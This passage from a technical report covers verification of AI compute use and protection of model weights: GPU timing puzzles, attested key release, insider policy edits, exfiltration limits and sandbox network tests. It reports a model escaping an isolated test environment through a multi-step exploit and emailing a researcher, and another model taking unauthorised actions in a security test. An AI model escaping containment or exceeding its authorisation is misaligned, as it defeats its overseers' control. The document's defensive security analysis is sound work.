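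Power readings are better at exposing a false claim that GPUs were idle than at distinguishing training from serving. Scher and Thiergart expect classification by power use to be difficult when a well-resourced operator is trying to mislead the verifier, because the operator can make one kind of work look like another. It might become feasible if the verifier could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like on that cluster. Baker and colleagues also list predicting how efficiently a given job should run as an unsolved problem. Without that prediction, an operator could declare that a job ran slowly and use the spare capacity for undeclared work.

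Most of these measures are not ready to use.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing and secure boot in AI chips | Deployed for security, but proposed as a way to log what chips are doing |
| Rerunning samples of replies | Prototyped |
| Rerunning samples of training on a cluster both sides trust | Proposed |
| Network taps that check traffic against declared jobs | Proposed |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Proposed |
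| Power readings that check declared jobs | Proposed, though ordinary power meters are in use |
| Inspections and interviews | Established in other fields, proposed for AI agreements |
| Timed puzzles for GPUs | Prototyped |

Inspections need the least preparation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include devices outside the chips and three include rerunning declared work. Inspectors can't see what a GPU is computing, but they can find unlisted machines and, if other methods fail, confirm that the operator has switched the GPUs off.

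### Timing and memory tests on untrusted GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check an operator's claim that a GPU is idle without trusting the GPU's own usage counters or the computer that reads them. The verifier gives the GPU a fresh puzzle and measures how long it takes to answer. If the GPU is secretly running something else, the two jobs compete for the same resources and the answer arrives late.

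They designed four tests:

| Test | What the GPU does | What it occupies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Tries many inputs until one has a hash below a set value | Many processing cores and memory |
| Delay function | Squares a large number repeatedly, with each step needing the previous result | Ordinary cores, for a predictable time |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies large random matrices | Tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models |
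| Memory residency | Hashes a large block of random data with a new nonce | GPU memory |

The verifier can check this work without repeating all of it. For example, to check that matrices A and B multiply to C, he picks a random vector *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. If the entries of *r* are random zeros and ones, each comparison catches a wrong answer at least half the time. The researchers used five comparisons, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all.

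In the memory test, the verifier places random data in GPU memory in advance, much as in a proof of erasure, and sends the nonce at an unpredictable moment. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the delay should reveal the move.

The team ran the tests on NVIDIA GPUs of the Turing and Hopper generations. On a T4, a small Turing GPU, they measured proof-of-work times while the GPU ran no language model, a 1.1-billion-parameter model or a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model delayed the proof of work moderately, and the larger one delayed it more.

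The proof-of-work times vary widely because each guess succeeds by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. To detect a 10% slowdown with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier would need about 860 solved puzzles. The delay function needs fewer trials because its times vary much less. Both tests use a lot of electricity if they run continuously.

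Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as rough indicators, not proofs. An operator might forward a puzzle to another machine instead of solving it on the GPU being tested. The researchers try to prevent this with tasks that suit GPUs and with a fingerprint based on rounding errors, but the fingerprint identifies only the model of GPU, so another GPU of the same model could solve the puzzle. An operator could also pause a hidden job while the GPU solves an occasional puzzle.

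The results reported under load also come from inference, so they show that the tests can detect a busy GPU, but not that they can distinguish training from serving. In the running example, the server is supposed to be busy answering customers, so a late response to a test would prove very little. The tests are more useful for GPUs that the operator has agreed to leave idle.

### Work that nobody declares

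A verifier can rerun only logged work. If the operator stops logging for an hour and trains a model, every logged reply will still pass the check. Taps, power readings and inspections can reveal that some hours are missing from the logs, but only for machines the verifier knows about.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, enforcement first fails at finding hidden machines. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but identified the facilities housing only 15%. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 GPUs, but may miss smaller ones. At the same power per GPU, an eight-GPU server running a stolen copy of the example model would draw about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of that threshold.

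## Using a verified mode to grant or refuse access

The key service in the running example has to decide from its evidence whether to release a key. It can't release part of a key when only part of the evidence is convincing, and it can't take back a key it released by mistake. The developer also has to decide who may change the rule that the key service applies, and what happens to a server that fails a later check.

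### How the key reaches one server

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 can use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. Release then takes six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with the data key, encrypts ("wraps") the data key with the wrapping key, and stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
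2. The server starts the loader in a TEE. The loader copies in the encrypted weights and generates a temporary key pair.
3. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the wrapped key, along with an attestation report that contains its temporary public key.
4. The key service verifies the report and compares its contents with the policy.
5. If everything passes, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
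6. The loader decrypts the data key, then the weights.

The loader program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. The same program can therefore load many different models. To get the weights, a thief no longer has to learn a key, but must satisfy or change the policy.

The details of the policy determine how much assurance a passed check gives. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for serving models on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Its client requires that debugging is off and that the measurements match, but it accepts a CPU whose firmware status is "OutOfDate". This avoids an outage whenever Intel releases new firmware, though it also admits servers with publicly known flaws. A user might accept that risk for one prompt, but the developer shouldn't accept it for the key, because a leaked key permanently exposes the whole model.

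### What Anthropic proposes and what it has deployed

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the 2025 paper as a set of design principles. Anthropic's accompanying *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the work as early-stage and does not predict which features will result from it.

The system Anthropic was building at the time was weaker than the full design. Its loader runs on a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a build server has signed. The features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established, so Anthropic relied on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor. This setup can stop an intruder in Anthropic's own software, but it offers little protection against a dishonest provider.

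The *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in which Anthropic publishes its safety goals and reports on them, has more recent information. The table combines the roadmap's update of 19 October 2026 with the 2025 announcement and an Anthropic report describing ASL-3, the company's standard for protecting weights against non-state attackers.

| Measure | Status in Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing traffic, and approval by two people | Listed among the ASL-3 security measures |
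| Signatures on all internal token traffic | In use; caught one harmless integrity fault |
| Checking that outputs come from particular weights | Prototype, running on production inference |
| Inference in isolated environments | Planned for "the near future" |
| Independent key servers run by other parties | Under exploration in 2025 |
| Key release only to attested servers | Described in 2025; the 2026 roadmap doesn't report it as deployed |

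Anthropic removes some details of its current protections from the public roadmap, so the lack of a reported deployment is weak evidence that nothing has been deployed. The company also built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security practices, but admits that it didn't add matching physical controls.

Outsiders disagree about how well the weights are protected today. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres process Claude's weights, and that Anthropic probably can't verify who enters them. This is largely an inference from where customers can buy access to Claude. Anthropic's 2025 statement about relying on its providers is consistent with the argument, but neither source shows what controls exist in a particular building.

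### Passports and background checks

Companies already sell attested inference to protect customers' prompts. The decision to send a prompt works like key release, except that the customer is the relying party and the prompt is the secret.

Evidence can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party gets the evidence from the server and either appraises it or has a verifier do so.

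Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that uses both, depending on the processor. In each case, a program on the customer's side, called a proxy, sends nothing until the checks pass.

| | AMD SEV-SNP server | Intel TDX server |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Background check | Passport |
| Who appraises the CPU evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who appraises the GPU evidence | NVIDIA's service, then the proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
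| What keeps it fresh | A new nonce from the proxy each time it fetches the server's encryption key | A token that expires after a few minutes |

The passport saves time when many clients use one server. *OpenPcc* reports that a combined check of both processors took about two seconds on a machine with an Intel CPU and an H100. The Intel token is valid for 300 seconds, so one check can serve every request in that period. But the relying party has to accept that the server's state may have changed since Intel checked it.

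A background check suits the running example better. The server needs the key only when it starts, and two seconds is short compared with the 70 seconds it takes to read the weights from disk. The key service uses its own nonce, so it can confirm that the report was produced for this request. But the developer has to keep the reference values and the lists of revoked certificates up to date.

Cohere's web application also displays a badge with the current attestation status. Cohere's own software draws the badge, so a customer who distrusts Cohere should rely on the proxy instead.

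### Who can change the reference values

If an engineer adds the hash of a loader he wrote himself to the list of approved measurements, the key service will release the key to his loader, and every signature will be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that permission to edit the policy is therefore equivalent to access to the weights.

In their example, an intruder takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the encryption key's policy to give himself access, and decrypts the weights without having to attack a TEE.

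NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the reference values and the key-release policy to a separate authority, which by default has no administrative rights over the servers. An administrator who controls a server then can't also approve what it runs. Someone still controls the authority, and who does depends partly on where the key service runs.

| Location of the key service | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
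|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account | Few technical ones; it is the most convenient |
| The developer's own machine | The developer's administrators, or an intruder there | The developer has to build it securely and verify reports correctly |
| Inside the TEE that serves the model | Anyone who breaks that TEE | Some TEEs can't store a key across restarts |

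According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's guidance effectively requires the key to stay inside the TEE for models that need protection from the most capable attackers. This removes administrators from the list, but it also puts the key service on the hardware it has to check. In the running example, that hardware is in the operator's building, so a successful interposer attack could expose the key service too. In that case, the developer's own machine is a better place to run the key service.

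The key service can make misuse harder by rejecting any policy change that lacks valid signatures from two people. If each person's signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of both being stolen that year is 0.01%. The thefts are not independent if both people keep their keys on the same system, or if one administrator can appoint a new approver.

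A public log makes misuse easier to detect. Cohere publishes its policies as signed releases, and on AMD servers the proxy installs one only after checking that its signature ties it to the official release process and to Rekor, a public log. An attacker who gets a malicious policy through that process leaves a record that anyone can find. But a logged policy isn't necessarily safe, so somebody has to review it. For weights, detecting misuse afterwards is too late, so the developer could have the key service wait a day before using a new entry, which would give reviewers time to object.

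The reviewers need to know what program a new measurement stands for, and they can't work that out from a 48-byte hash alone. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that without one, whoever builds the loader can add functions that don't appear in the source code the others reviewed.

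The authority also has to remove the measurement of any loader it retires, or an attacker can start the old version and exploit its flaws.

### Re-check intervals and limits on outgoing traffic

After the key's release, the developer can request a new report at intervals. Suppose an intruder gains control just after a check and starts sending the decrypted weights out of the building. The most data that can leave before somebody stops him is:

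leak = *r* × (*t* + *d*)

Here *r* is the speed of the outgoing connection, *t* is the time until the next check, and *d* is the time it takes to cut the connection after a failure. The table assumes a check every ten minutes and an immediate cut-off.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 140 GB | Share that can leave in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds | All of it |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 54% |
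| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 5.4% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 0.5% |

At 10 Gbit/s, re-checking every ten minutes would reveal the theft more than eight minutes after it ended. Even a 300-second attestation token would still be valid when the theft ended. Checking every minute would still let out more than half of the file. Re-checking therefore has to be combined with a limit on outgoing traffic, which is easy to impose on a server that sends only text. At 6,000 tokens per second and four bytes per token, the replies amount to about 0.2 Mbit/s. Formatting can multiply that many times, but a limit of 100 Mbit/s should still leave plenty of room.

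The intruder can shorten the transfer by rounding the weights to 4 bits first. The resulting 35 GB would take 47 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and the intruder could copy out 21% of it between checks. The developer should base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

A traffic limit doesn't protect the data key, which is only 32 bytes long and crosses a 100 Mbit/s connection in less than three millionths of a second. An intruder who steals the key and can also download the encrypted file from cloud storage can decrypt it anywhere. The loader should erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and the storage should refuse to send even the encrypted file to unknown machines. Using a different data key for each server's copy also limits what one stolen key can decrypt.

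The limit has to operate outside the server, in a device that the intruder can't reconfigure. In the running example, the operator owns the building's network, so the developer would need to supply and seal that device. The device still wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Re-checks also miss any attack that leaves the report unchanged. In that case, the limit only delays the loss, and somebody has to notice 3.1 hours of unusual traffic.

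When a re-check fails, the key service can refuse the next key and alert the people who can disconnect the server, but it can't recall the key it has already released. Requiring the server to keep renewing its permission doesn't change this, because a stolen copy running on the thief's machine won't request a renewal.

### The cost of false alarms

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 servers every hour, and a check wrongly fails 0.1% of the time. That gives:

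10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms per hour

This adds up to 87,600 false alarms a year. If one server is compromised that year and the check detects it, only one alarm in 87,601 is genuine. If each alarm takes an engineer half an hour to investigate, five engineers have to be on duty around the clock, or about 21 people working 40 hours a week. Checking every ten minutes instead of every hour would require six times as many engineers.

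The provider can reduce this by automating the first response. When a server fails, a program cuts its outgoing traffic, sends its customers' requests elsewhere and repeats the check. If the errors are random and independent, both checks fail one time in a million, so the engineers get an alarm about every four days. If the repeat takes a minute, these errors keep fewer than one server in the fleet out of service on average. The program has to cut the traffic before repeating the check, because otherwise a real intruder gets extra time.

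Many errors are systematic. A GPU whose measurements changed after a legitimate repair will fail every time until somebody updates the driver. If the provider installs new software before the authority approves its measurements, all 10,000 servers fail together.

### Refusing by default, and emergency access

A key service that refuses by default treats an expired certificate, an unresponsive verifier, or a missing field as a failed check. Otherwise, an attacker who couldn't forge a passing report could get the key by blocking a failing one.

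The same rule is harder to apply to servers that already hold the weights. If the verification service has an outage, none of the 10,000 servers can pass its next check, but shutting them down wouldn't take back the keys they already hold. A reasonable compromise is to refuse all requests for new keys and let running servers continue for a fixed period under the traffic limit. At 100 Mbit/s, a 30-minute period exposes at most 22.5 GB per server, or 16% of the model. But if a server's report has the debug bit set, the provider should disconnect that server at once, because the report is positive evidence of the wrong mode.

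Refusals add to the outages that the machines' operator can already cause. Cohere and NVIDIA both acknowledge that the operator can stop the protected software, even without being able to read its memory.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. This suits a model that a few machines load once a month. But if 10,000 servers each restarted every 30 days, the key service would receive about 14 requests an hour and would rarely be offline.

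Sooner or later, a fault will stop every server from getting a key, and somebody will want an override. Whoever controls an override that skips attestation can get the weights, so an intruder would target it first. It is safer to let two people jointly approve an additional reference value for a few hours, such as the one for the previous version of the loader, while every other check stays in force. The key still goes only to a TEE with debugging off. The approval should expire automatically and appear in the log, and the developer should rehearse the procedure.

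### Testing a network before a run starts

Test environments need the same kind of gate. Anthropic's false statement that an environment had no internet access could have been caught before the first run if a separate component had tried to connect. The component should work as follows:

1. It starts at the same point in the network as the model will, with the same settings and permissions.
2. It tries to look up outside names and to reach several outside addresses, using different protocols and any proxy that the environment offers.
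3. A receiver on the internet records whatever arrives, because a message can get out even when no reply comes back.
4. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

The run proceeds only if the component fails to connect, but a component that has crashed or contains a mistyped address also fails to connect. The tester should therefore first test the component on a network known to be open and confirm that it connects. If it doesn't, its failure to connect in the test environment doesn't show that the environment is closed.

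A valid result covers only the routes tested, at the time of the test. Someone could open the network an hour later or start the model on an untested machine. An approved connection can also reach further than its owner intended. For example, an internal server that fetches software packages may pass messages outside the network.

Unlike the component, a capable model might also look for ways to break out. Anthropic's researchers placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in an isolated environment and told it to try to escape. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model developed a multi-step exploit, gained internet access and emailed a researcher. A connection test beforehand could have passed, because the route didn't exist until the model made it, so the environment also needs monitoring during the run.

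Such a test also can't help when the connection is intentional. Anthropic recounts that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The network was in its declared mode, so preventing the harm depended on limiting what the model could do with the connection.

### What confidential computing costs

If protected servers were much slower, operators would have a strong reason to leave the protection off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each job with protection on and off on one machine with an Intel CPU and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and models. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also publish the unfavorable results.

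| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted for confidential computing | Under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Four GPUs, adapted software, long replies | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, adapted software, long replies | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, adapted software, replies of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs at 16-bit precision | 10% to 13% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU hardly slows down. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, which the hardware has to encrypt. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a group removes most of this delay. Standard software can also make the GPU wait while each new token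 is copied to the CPU, but copying in the background removes that wait. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up, which is why training and short replies slow down more.

Loading the weights also takes longer, but this happens only at start-up. The encrypted connection to one GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. At those speeds, sending 140 GB over a single connection would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about three.

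Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation, but *OpenPcc* did, on an H100 serving a small Llama model. The median delay before the first token was 6.7% longer than on an unprotected server of the same design, and the speed of the remaining tokens was 3.8% lower.

To match the output of 10,000 unprotected servers, an operator would need to buy about 310 more servers if protection reduces output by 3%, or about 5,400 more if it reduces output by 35%. The operator should therefore check the software before concluding that protection is too expensive.

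### Which evidence supports which mode

No single kind of evidence covers all six facts in the example server's mode. The table leaves out self-reports because they can catch an honest mistake about any of the six.

| Fact | Hardware attestation | Challenge to the contents | Tests of replies | Recomputation or outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Yes, if measured software checks the weights and the launch options | Shows that the data are present, not that the model uses them | Often detects another model, seldom a coarser copy | Strong for logged replies |
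| Encryption outside protected memory | Yes, if it covers CPU, GPU and loader | Only for some archived files | No | No |
| TEE in production mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safeguards on | Yes, if it measures the filters and their settings | No | Partly, by sending forbidden requests | Partly, if logs record the filters' decisions |
| Network closed | Only the server's own settings | No | No | Partly, through connection tests and network taps |
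| Serving only | Partly, if the approved software can't train | No | May reveal retraining afterwards | Can reveal large training runs |

A "yes" in this table applies only to the machines and routes that somebody checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later corrected a safety report because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Even a perfect check of the public service's filters would have missed the contractor chats. The developer needs a list of every route to the model before it accepts "safeguards on".

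For a decision as serious as key release, the developer will want more than one kind of evidence. Two checks are worth much more than one only if they can fail separately. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that an attacker defeats each check by itself, and *s* the chance that he defeats something both depend on. The chance that he gets past both is:

P = *s* + (1 − *s*)*ab*

If all three chances are 1%, P is 1.01%, so the second check adds almost nothing. If the checks share nothing, *s* is zero and P is 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

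A root of trust is a key or component that a check relies on without verifying it, and many checks that look separate share one. On an Intel server, the debug bit, the loader's measurement, Modelwrap's root hash and a receipt tied to the same attestation report all depend on Intel's signing keys, so an attacker with one stolen key can forge them all. Intel also offers customers proof that its attestation service ran unmodified code, and Cohere recommends using that proof to check the service. The proof guards against a dishonest employee at the service, but it consists of reports from Intel's own SGX enclaves, so it adds much less protection if Intel's hardware or signing keys are compromised.

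The operator can also be a shared root. Apple designs the chips for its Private Cloud Compute service, runs the servers and certifies the hardware. *OpenPcc* criticises this arrangement because Apple is vouching for itself. Using an Intel or AMD processor in another company's data centre avoids that particular overlap.

In the running example, seeded recomputation on the developer's own hardware is a better second check alongside attestation than another Intel-signed statement, because it doesn't rely on Intel's keys. But the developer has to collect the replies itself. If the logs come from the server and are authenticated only by an Intel signature, both checks rely on Intel's keys.
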